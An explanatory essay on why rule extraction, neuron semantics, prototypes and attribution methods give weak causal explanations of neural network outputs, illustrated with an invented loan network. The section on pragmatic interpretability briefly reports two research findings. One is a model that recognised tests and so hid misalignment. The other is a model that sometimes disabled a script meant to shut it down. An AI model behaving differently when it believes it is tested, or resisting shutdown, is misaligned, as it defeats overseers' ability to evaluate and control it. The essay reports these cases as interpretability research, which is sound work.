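# Why rule extraction, neuron semantics and prototype examples struggle to give quantitative causal explanations of model outputs

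## The three families of methods and the language of cause and effect

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. No programmer writes the rule by which the network labels a photograph "zebra" or turns a loan application into a credit score, so nobody can look it up afterwards. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does. Three of its older families of methods extract if-then rules from the network, assign meanings to its internal parts, or show typical examples. People who must defend or contest a particular output often want a narrower, causal explanation that measures how much a given input changes the output and identifies the internal parts through which it does so.

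The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or an applicant's income and debts. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common σ, the rectifier or ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, a neuron that receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 outputs 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer receives the activations of the previous one. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

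### Rules, meanings, examples and scores

Suppose a network sorts animals into species. A rule-extraction method might return the rule "if it has stripes and hooves, then the answer is zebra". A neuron-semantics method might find that one hidden neuron responds strongly to animals' heads. The third family would produce a prototype, which is a real or synthetic picture of what the network treats as a typical zebra.

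*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) places these families in one scheme. It sorts methods by whether they explain a trained network or change the training to make the network easier to explain, by how much of the input space an explanation covers (one prediction, a neighbourhood or the whole space), and by the type of explanation. It lists four types in order of decreasing explanatory power: logic rules, hidden semantics (the meanings of neurons or layers), attribution, and examples.

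"Explanatory power" here means something close to explicitness. A rule can be used as it stands, but a heat map over a photograph needs a viewer to infer, for example, that the network was relying on the beak. An example leaves still more to the viewer. The ranking also partly follows from how Zhang and colleagues define interpretability, as the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms. They hold that explanations should ideally be logical rules or convertible into them, which puts rules first. The ranking does not depend on whether the condition in a rule makes the network answer as it does, and even a fully explicit rule can contain the wrong input.

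Attribution, the type of method outside the three families, looks most like an answer to "by how much" because it gives every input a signed score for its share in one prediction. That score is not necessarily a causal effect, as a small function from the same survey shows. Let y = x₁ + x₂ as long as the sum stays below 1, and y = 1 from there on. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.8 the output is already at its maximum, so the gradient, the rate at which y responds to a tiny change in an input, is 0 for both inputs. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the straight line from a reference input (here 0, 0), gives each input 0.5. Yet setting x₁ to 0 and leaving x₂ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, a change of 0.2. SHAP, another popular method, also gives 0.5, the average of that 0.2 and the 0.8 that x₁ contributes when x₂ is 0. All of these numbers are correct, but only 0.2 measures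 how much this output changes when x₁ is set to 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that their users rarely state. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The scores can sensibly be used as a list of candidate causes to test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats SHAP scores for the internal features of a language model as correlational, then tests them separately by zeroing or shifting those features and measuring what the model does.

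### Interventions, effects and causal models

The question "by how much does this input change the output?" is causal on any reading, even though researchers dispute whether every explanation has to be causal. Most of the vocabulary it requires comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

An intervention, written do(x = value), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses the example of a shop's prices. Past records show how much the shop sold when the price was high, but they do not show what will happen if the owner doubles the price tomorrow, because whatever caused the earlier price rises may also have affected sales.

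A causal effect is the difference in output between two interventions on the same variable, for one input or averaged over a stated set of inputs. In the function with the ceiling, moving x₁ from 0.8 to 0 lowers the output by 0.2 when x₂ is 0.8 and by 0.8 when x₂ is 0. The size of x₁'s effect is therefore undefined until we specify the two values of x₁ being compared and the inputs considered.

The effect of an intervention also depends on whether it acts on the world or on the network. An applicant whose income rises may pay off some debt, which changes two inputs to a credit model, but an analyst who types a higher income into the model leaves the debt unchanged. Working out the first effect requires a causal model of applicants, whereas the second is an effect within the network. Karimi (2026) makes the same distinction in *Position*, which argues that explainable AI is causal inquiry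 in disguise. In that paper, "why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world's causal model, while a question about internal architecture or weights is about the network's. We are concerned here with effects within the network.

A causal graph joins variables by arrows from direct cause to effect. With an equation for each variable it becomes a structural causal model. In the notation of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on spurious findings in the field, each variable inside the system obeys

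Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's parents, the variables with arrows into it, and Uᵢ for whatever reaches it from outside the system. The model also includes a probability distribution over those outside influences. An intervention on Vᵢ deletes the variable's equation and writes a constant in its place. On the graph, the arrows into Vᵢ disappear and the arrows out of it stay, so the new value flows on to everything downstream and nothing flows back up. Some interventions are softer: an experimenter can replace the equation with a different equation instead of a constant.

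### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what claims interpretability evidence can support, applies these levels to language models. Its running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Pearl's everyday question | The question about refusal |
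|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y ∣ x) | What does a symptom tell me about the disease? | Do certain activations go together with refusal? |
| Intervention, P(y ∣ do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual, P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | For this one prompt, where the model complied, which change in activations would have made it refuse? |

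Evidence from one level of the table does not support a claim at a higher level. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, and it predicts refusal well from some layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. If the researcher then overwrites the layer's activations and the refusal rate changes, the result shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A counterfactual result applies only to the run it describes, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model.

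Even a very accurate probe trained on a great deal of data cannot replace intervention. Suppose two tiny networks each have an input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, A and B, which both copy x. The logit is 3B in the first network and 3A in the second. In both networks, A, B and x always agree, and the logit is 3 when they are 1 and 0 when they are 0, so A predicts the output perfectly. Under do(A = 0) with x = 1, however, the first network still outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. A therefore has no causal effect on the output in the first network and accounts for all of it in the second. More observations cannot distinguish the two networks, because A and B differ only under intervention.

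This problem extends beyond the toy example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

The levels can also describe what a network learns, as distinct from what people can learn about the network. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning, in which a network fits recorded pairs of inputs and answers, at the first level. It places multi-armed bandits, which are programs that try actions and observe the rewards, at the second. A credit model trained on past loans therefore learns only associations about borrowers, but an analyst can still run second-level experiments on the model itself.

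Networks differ most from patients at the third level. Pearl notes that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. The standard procedure for computing a counterfactual works around this in three steps. It infers the outside circumstances of the case from what happened, changes the variable in question, and computes the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues are wary of counterfactual claims in interpretability, arguing that swapping an activation performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

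For a single activation in a deterministic network, that warning seems too strict. The input is the entire outside circumstance, and the network's own code is the structural model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes in its set-up that fixing the input and the intervention also fixes all the activations and the output. An analyst can therefore rerun the same input with one activation changed and observe what would have happened. (If the network uses random numbers, the analyst has to hold those fixed too.) The warning does apply when the variable is a human concept, such as "recognises that the request is harmful", because no line of code gives the equation for that.

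Confusion between the levels appears to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They assigned each claim a level largely by its verb ("encodes", "mediates"). Because authors may use such verbs loosely, the figure measures possible overstatements rather than false findings.

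### An exact graph that nobody can read

A doctor who wants a causal model of a disease has to infer the graph from data, with the constant worry that some unmeasured factor lies behind two of the measured ones. With a neural network the graph is already there. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes out a small case:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. These three lines are both the program and a structural causal model, with X as the outside influence and one equation for each remaining variable. Fixing a neuron in H₂ at zero is an intervention in the sense defined above. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate when experimenters remove a part, includes a section headed "the compute graph is the causal graph". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the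 causal model consists of the network together with a distribution of inputs. A neuron's average effect over arithmetic problems is therefore a different quantity from its average effect over factual questions.

The analyst already has the exact causal model, including its equations, and can intervene on any variable repeatedly, but this settles less than one might hope. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons, and thereby reproduce the architecture that the engineers designed. Two fully connected layers of a thousand neurons each have a million arrows between them. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that is small by present standards, has 62 million parameters. Karimi calls work on the computation graph a success of exact causal discovery, but adds that tracking billions of low-level nodes does not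 scale to human comprehension. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate models with only a handful of interacting components.

The graph's size is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues call the Linux source code interpretable, even though a developer may find it overwhelming. But Linux has comments and meaningful function names. The variables in a network's own graph are activations, which are unnamed numbers, and a loan officer learns nothing from an arrow between two of them with a weight of −0.37. The graph therefore fails the second half of the survey's definition, which requires understandable terms.

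Answering the original question therefore requires a graph with few variables, names that people understand, and correct numbers on the arrows. Building one means merging many neurons into one variable (the theory of causal abstraction covers when this is legitimate) and leaving out arrows that seem too weak to matter. Either step can make the numbers wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating any explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network, and scoring it on a declared set of causal questions. The analyst uses both the network and the surrogate to answer each question, for instance "what does the logit become under do(A = 0)?". If the network's logit falls to 2.1 and the small graph predicts 1.8, the error on that question is 0.3, and the explanation's score is the average error over the whole set. It is easy to check an explanation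 of a toy such as the loan network, which has three inputs and exactly known effects. For a large network, the analyst has to choose which questions to ask, and a small graph can do well on those and still be wrong about the rest.

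## Stating the causal question and answering it by intervention

The question "Why was this application rejected?" has no numerical answer until the analyst chooses which variable to set, which two values of it to compare, which applicants to average over, what scale to measure the output on, and whether to hold the other inputs fixed. Each of these choices can change the number.

### The loan network

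The choices are easiest to follow in a network small enough to work out by hand. The loan network is an invented example: nobody trained it and no lender uses it. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. They record whether an applicant owns a car (x₁), has a job (x₂) and owns a home (x₃). Three hidden neurons feed the score y:

h₁ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

h₂ = x₂

h₃ = x₁

y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃

The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The neuron h₁ is active only for applicants who have both a job and a home. The neuron h₃ copies the car input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the model's output.

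Among the applicants, the job and home inputs are independent, and each takes either of its two values with probability 1/2. The car input equals the job input in 95% of cases, whatever the values of job and home.

| Job (x₂) | Home (x₃) | h₁ | h₂ | Score y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | accept |

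The true effects on the score follow directly from the table:

- **Car.** Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes h₃ and nothing else, so its effect is 0 for everyone.
- **Job.** Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 for people without a home and 3 for people with one. Half the applicants own a home, so the mean effect is 2.
- **Home.** Moving x₃ from 0 to 1 adds nothing for people without a job and 2 for people with one, a mean of 1.

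A job adds 3 points for a homeowner, 2 through h₁ and 1 through h₂. The whole effect of owning a home passes through h₁.

Judged by association, the car looks almost as important as the job, although it has no effect. People with a job score 2 on average, and people without one score 0. Since 95% of car owners have a job, they average 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Only 5% of the other applicants have a job, so they average 0.1. Car owners therefore score 1.8 points higher, close to the 2-point gap between people with and without a job. The lender accepts 95% of car owners and 5% of everyone else.

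*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several senses in which a feature can fail to matter. The prediction function may never change with it, it may be statistically independent of the output, it may add no information once the other features are known, leaving it out may not reduce predictive accuracy, or setting it may leave the output's distribution unchanged. The car is statistically dependent on the output but fails to matter in every other sense. That dependence can have legal weight, because demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute. If car ownership were such an attribute, the loan network would violate parity by 90 percentage points without using the attribute, and an auditor could correctly report either "no effect" or "large disparity".

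### Values, inputs and scale

As in the function with the ceiling, the starting point matters: do(x₂ = 0) lowers the score by 3 for an applicant who has a job and a home, while do(x₂ = 1) raises it by only 1 for one who has neither. Single effects also need not add up. For the applicant who has neither, a home alone adds 0 and a job alone adds 1, but both together add 3. There is no fact about how much of that 3 "belongs" to the home, only conventions for dividing it. (For a hidden neuron, which has no obvious "absent" value, the choice of replacement matters even more, and any causal graph of the network inherits it.)

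An average effect also depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants owned homes, the mean effect of a job would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 instead of 2, even though the network's weights would be unchanged.

An effect can disappear when the output is measured on a different scale. Owning a home adds 1 point to the score on average but has no effect on the decision, because the lender accepts everyone with a job and rejects everyone without one. A rejected applicant who is told that home ownership "contributes to the score" might therefore buy a home and still be rejected. Converting scores to probabilities distorts effects more mildly. Suppose a final step applied the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities, to y − 0.5. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 would become 0.38, 0.62 and 0.92. A job would then add 0.24 for people without a home and 0.55 for people with one, so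 the second effect would be 2.2 times the first instead of 3 times. *FADO* (2026), a method for learning causal effects from data, also divides each difference between two interventions by the outcome's standard deviation, so that outcomes in different units can be compared. This would change the job's effect from 2 to 1.63.

An example of a fully stated question is how much the mean score over these applicants differs between do(x₂ = 1) and do(x₂ = 0), with car and home left as they are. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity specified this closely an estimand, a term from statistics. People most often leave out the clause about car and home.

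### When inputs are correlated

Researchers have debated that clause mainly in connection with Shapley values, which SHAP computes. To calculate them, the analyst reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much revealing each input changes the expected score. Computing an expected score requires values for the inputs still hidden. The observational version draws these from applicants who share the revealed values, so revealing that the applicant has a car makes it likely that the drawn values include a job. The interventional version draws them from all applicants.

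For an applicant with a car, a job and a home, whose score is 3 against an average of 1, the results are:

| Input | Change in score if set to 0 | Interventional Shapley value | Observational Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Job | −3 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Home | −2 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

Both columns of Shapley values add up to 2, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The observational version assigns substantial credit to the car, which the network does not use, and ranks the home above the job. The interventional version correctly assigns zero to the car and ranks the job above the home. Its values for job and home are still well below the effects in the second column, because it averages over hypothetical applicants and splits the joint contribution of job and home between them.

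Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version by distinguishing an applicant's real features from the numbers someone types into the program. The typed numbers don't influence each other. If the analyst fixes some of them, the rest therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output under the intervention is the average output over that distribution. The only causal knowledge this requires is that inputs cause outputs.

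Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict loan defaults. They then ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other and replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, in order of rank. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the other. But this result was close to guaranteed, because their model was linear on the log-odds scale they measured, and in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

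Their second experiment favoured the observational version. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature out of a correlated group and drop the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes, because genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated neighbour still received credit. This gives a biologist a better list of genes to test next, but it doesn't measure the effect of any gene.

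### Input combinations that never occur

Holding the other inputs fixed can produce unrealistic combinations. Under do(x₁ = 1), every applicant gets a car, so half of them have a car and no job, which is true of only 2.5% of real applicants. In other data the combinations are absurd. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, repeats an example in which shuffling a pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

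The loan network behaves sensibly on such inputs because its formula covers them, but a trained network may not. Suppose car and job always matched in the training data, and we add to the loan network a fourth neuron, h₄ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with an outgoing weight of 5. This neuron outputs 0 for every real applicant, so the network fits the training data equally well with or without it. Yet the mean effect of the car is 0 without the neuron and 2.5 with it. The 2.5 is a true effect within that network, and it matters if applicants might lie on the form, but it would mislead anyone trying to understand how the network treats honest ones.

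Permutation importance constantly runs into this problem. The method shuffles one input's values among the applicants and measures how much the model's error grows. If we take the loan network's own score as the correct answer and square the errors, shuffling gives an importance of 2.5 for the job, 1 for the home and 0 for the car. Shuffling only among applicants whose other inputs match keeps unrealistic combinations rare. But applicants who match on car ownership mostly match on employment too, so a shuffled job value differs from the original in 9.5% of cases instead of 50%. The importance of the job falls to 0.475, below that of the home, although the job is the strongest cause in the network.

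*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this underestimation in general terms. Restricted shuffling estimates how much accuracy would fall if a new model were trained without the variable, and that model could use the car in place of the job. The restriction also weakens when there are many inputs, because few people match on all of them and the analyst has to group people broadly.

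Borgonovo and colleagues propose subtler fixes. In one, the analyst rescales each feature so that its values follow a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts back. They prove that the new data points follow the original distribution if the dependence between features fits a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model. Another fix moves each real data point a short step along one feature and adds up the changes in the model's output. Both keep the inputs close to the real data, but the first still measures only the information that a feature does not share with the others, and the second does not work for a yes-or-no input, which cannot be moved a short step. For an effect within the network, it seems better to keep the plain intervention and report how many of the tested combinations occur in real data.

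### Effects in the network and effects in the world

So far we have asked what happens when someone changes a number in the program. Watson argues that much of the dispute over correlated inputs comes from confusing this question with one about the system the program describes. Causal inference about the system is hard, but causal inference about the model is easy as long as the model is not retraining, does not involve random sampling and takes little compute to query.

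An effect can even have opposite directions at the two levels. Watson describes a model that assigned asthmatic pneumonia patients a low probability of death. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. Within the model, adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk. It doesn't follow that asthma protects against pneumonia, or that a hospital could safely send these patients home.

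The applicant data may not reveal how giving someone a car would change their score. Suppose people buy cars after they find work. Then giving an unemployed applicant a car doesn't change the score. Suppose instead that people find work because they own a car and can commute. Then giving someone a car raises the probability of a job from 5% to 95%, and the expected score by 1.8. Both stories fit the same data, and the car's effect within the network is 0 in both. Work such as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) accounts for effects that pass from one input to another by placing the inputs in a structural causal model, which someone has to supply. For questions about the system, Watson recommends combining such a model with importance measures that condition on the other inputs. The conditional importance of the car is zero in both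 stories, so telling them apart depends on the causal model.

Surrogates raise the same ambiguity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured fit by R², the share of variation a model accounts for, which replaces the share of matching answers when outputs are numerical. The surrogate accounted for 0.92 of the variation in the network's predictions but only 0.67 of the variation in the actual costs. The network reached 0.87 on the actual costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to them reached 0.78. The surrogate would be expected to predict costs somewhat less well than that linear model, because it was not fitted to the actual costs. Still, its high fidelity to the network was a poor guide to how well it captured what drives insurance costs, and fitting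 a linear model directly to the costs would have served that purpose better.

A second experiment, on Californian house prices, separated the two kinds of accuracy more sharply. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and among the richest 10%, yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better among the richest. Fidelity did not reflect this reversal because it measures agreement with the network, which predicted prices poorly among the richest. These are small regression tasks with one modest network each, so the figures will not carry over to other models, but the distinction between matching the network and predicting prices accurately will also apply to other models and the outcomes they predict.

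### How much causal knowledge an explanation needs

Karimi sets the highest standard. He lists six questions that people ask AI systems about the data, the model's workings and particular decisions, and calls an answer accurate and complete if it matches exactly what the true structural causal model predicts. He argues that the true causal model is sufficient for such answers because it determines every observational, interventional and counterfactual quantity. He also argues that it is necessary, since a causal model with even one wrong equation will answer at least one of the six questions wrongly.

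Explanation methods often contradict each other, and without a stated causal question, nobody can say which one is wrong. Because we have the loan network's equations, we can say that a credit of 0.525 for the car is wrong as an account of what the network uses.

The proof of necessity is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also applies to the six questions together, and answering only one of them requires far less. For example, deleting h₃ from the loan network changes the causal model but doesn't change any effect of car, job or home on the score. Karimi calls the result a "normative ideal", comparable to the best possible classifier, which people approximate but never have. He also grants that correlational explanations may be enough when the aim is only to detect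 patterns, biases or anomalies.

Joshi and colleagues ask, more modestly, that researchers keep each claim to the level of its evidence and state the estimand, the kind of intervention, and the rival explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. Their best argument is the record of findings that held in one setting and failed in the next. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. If researchers state what a finding assumes, others can check those assumptions before relying on the finding.

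The obvious objection is that this approach can be hard to apply. Inputs such as a job are easy to set, but for a concept spread over thousands of neurons the assumptions may be impossible to verify, and Joshi and colleagues admit that guarantees about counterfactuals are very hard to obtain in practice. Careful wording also doesn't ensure that a quantity is worth measuring. For example, the effect of a home on the loan score is exactly defined but useless to a rejected applicant.

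The pragmatic position starts from usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now judge work by proxy tasks, measurable tests whose success should indicate progress towards a larger goal. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete causal model to find this out. The DeepMind team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, and tracked how accurately they rebuilt the activations. The team learned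 more when it tested the prediction that probes built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. For the loan network, the rule "The network accepts car owners" predicts 95% of decisions correctly, which is an excellent result if the proxy task is predicting decisions. If the lender published the rule and everyone bought a car, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, still considers this danger the main weakness of the approach, because a proxy drifts further from its goal the harder people optimise it.

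The pragmatists often intervene in practice. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations is an intervention. So is rewriting a prompt, which was the decisive step when the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. The pragmatists reject the demand for a full causal model first. They also allow a proxy task to be a falsifiable prediction about the thing under study, and "setting x₂ to 0 will lower this applicant's score by 3" is such a prediction.

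## Extracting rules from a trained network

Researchers have been extracting if-then rules from neural networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 81 methods, of which 78 describe a whole network and three explain one decision at a time. Decompositional methods use the network's weights and activations to find rules for individual neurons or layers, then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs and fit rules to its outputs, without using its weights or activations.

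The usual measure of success is fidelity. For a network f, a set of rules g and N inputs from a stated distribution,

fidelity(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Replacing f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) with the true answer gives the rules' accuracy, which can be far from their fidelity, as in Eshbaugh's experiments.

### Reading rules from the weights

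The KT algorithm is one of the earliest decompositional methods. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT treats each neuron as on if its output is close to 1 and off if it is close to 0, and searches for combinations of inputs that turn the neuron on. Suppose a neuron has four yes-or-no inputs a, b, c and d with weights 3, 3, −3 and −1, and a bias of −4, and counts as on when the sum is above 0.

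1. KT sorts the inputs by the sign of their weights. Here a and b are positive, c and d negative.
2. It looks for combinations of positive inputs that turn the neuron on when the negative inputs are absent. Neither a nor b is enough alone (3 − 4 = −1), but together they are (6 − 4 = 2).
3. For each such combination, it works out which negative inputs must stay absent. Adding d leaves the sum at 1, but adding c lowers it to −1.
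4. It writes the rule "if a and b and not c, then the neuron is on".

KT finds rules for "off" by running the same search with the signs reversed. In a network with several layers, it finds rules for every neuron, then rewrites them until they contain only the network's inputs.

The sorting in step 1 greatly reduces the number of combinations to search. Without it, a rule could require each of n inputs to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, which makes about 3ⁿ combinations. Knowing the signs removes one option per input, leaving about 2ⁿ, because requiring a to be false, for example, can never help turn the neuron on. For 20 inputs, this cuts the search from 3.5 billion combinations to about a million, but with a few hundred inputs, 2ⁿ is still far too many to search. Zhang and colleagues note that KT therefore also limits the number of conditions in a rule, at the risk of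 missing some rules.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) points out that searches of this kind tend to return many versions of the same rule. If a neuron has equal positive weights for B, C and D and an equally large negative weight for E, the search may return four separate rules instead of the single rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} are true, then A". Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method looks for rules of this form directly. It groups links with similar weights, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, removes groups that make no difference, retrains the biases to correct for these changes, and writes out the remaining groups as rules.

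In their example, a neuron has four links with weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. If it needs a total of, say, 11 to switch on, one heavy link and all four light ones total only 10.5, but two heavy links total 12.2. The light links never change the result, so the rule becomes "if 2 of these 3 inputs are true". The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of links instead of exponentially.

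Towell and Shavlik tested M-of-N on two tasks with DNA sequences. One was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts to read a gene. On that task, a search similar to KT produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. M-of-N needed far fewer rules and agreed with the networks on 99% of the training examples, compared with 93% on the other task. On the examples that the networks got wrong, agreement fell to 10% and 31%. Promoter recognition has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagreed with a mistaken network, they gave the correct biological answer instead of reproducing the network's error. Such errors were too rare to lower the overall fidelity much, but a person who contests a decision is often asking about one of them.

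These networks were also unusually easy to interpret. Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' existing rules, so the hidden neurons had names before training began. The method assumes that training doesn't change what those neurons mean.

### Substituting layer by layer

We can apply the layerwise method to the loan network by hand. The score weights h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1, and the lender accepts any score of at least 0.5, so either neuron is enough and the rule is "accept if h₁ or h₂ is active". In the layer below, h₂ is active if the applicant has a job (x₂), and h₁ is active if the applicant has both a job and a home (x₂ and x₃). Substituting these conditions gives "accept if x₂, or x₂ and x₃", which simplifies to "accept if x₂".

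This rule matches the network's decision for every possible applicant, so its fidelity is 100% on any distribution. It also correctly implies that a home never changes the decision. But the rule omits x₃ and h₁, so it doesn't show that a home can add 2 points to the score.

Replacing the weights 2 and 1 with "or" removed the sizes of the effects, and the final simplification removed one of the paths. The intermediate rule, "accept if h₁ or h₂ is active", still correctly predicts that the network would accept an applicant with a job and a home under do(h₂ = 0), because h₁ alone contributes 2 points. The final rule can't represent this intervention because it omits h₂. The intermediate rules are therefore worth keeping for questions about internal parts, even when a shorter rule has the same fidelity.

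M-of-N would delete h₁ even earlier. One of its tests for unimportant groups sets a group's contribution to zero on each training example and keeps the group only if this switches the receiving neuron on or off in at least one example. Zeroing h₁ for an applicant with a job and a home lowers the score from 3 to 1, which is still an acceptance, so h₁ counts as unnecessary. The test is effectively a causal ablation, but it measures the effect on the decision instead of the score.

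In deeper networks, the substitution becomes a problem because it can multiply the number of rules at each layer. DeepRED, a method for networks with several hidden layers, uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. Each path through a tree is a rule. DeepRED first fits trees that predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer. For each condition in the resulting rules, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.3", it then fits a tree that predicts the condition from the previous layer, and so on down to the inputs. If a rule has three conditions and each can come about in four ways, substituting for all three produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each of those also has three conditions with four alternatives, the next layer brings the total to 4,096.

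*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this explosion by replacing all of a rule's conditions at once. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits a tree that predicts the network's final answer from that layer's activations. For each rule in this tree, it marks the training inputs that satisfy all the conditions, then fits a second tree that predicts the mark directly from the network's inputs. If the second tree has four rules, the original rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and decides the answer by a majority vote among those that apply.

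With the tree-building program that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, ECLAIRE's running time grows with the cube of the number of training examples but only in proportion to the number of layers. They tested it on six tasks, including breast-cancer prognosis and particle detection, using a 2016 laptop. ECLAIRE produced more accurate and more compact rule sets than DeepRED and its successor REM-D, and used far less time and memory.

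ECLAIRE is less useful for tracing causes through the network. The second tree maps the inputs directly to the layer in question, so no rule shows how one hidden layer affects the next. The final vote also doesn't correspond to anything in the network. On the loan network, ECLAIRE would find that h₂ alone predicts every decision, and none of its rules would include h₁.

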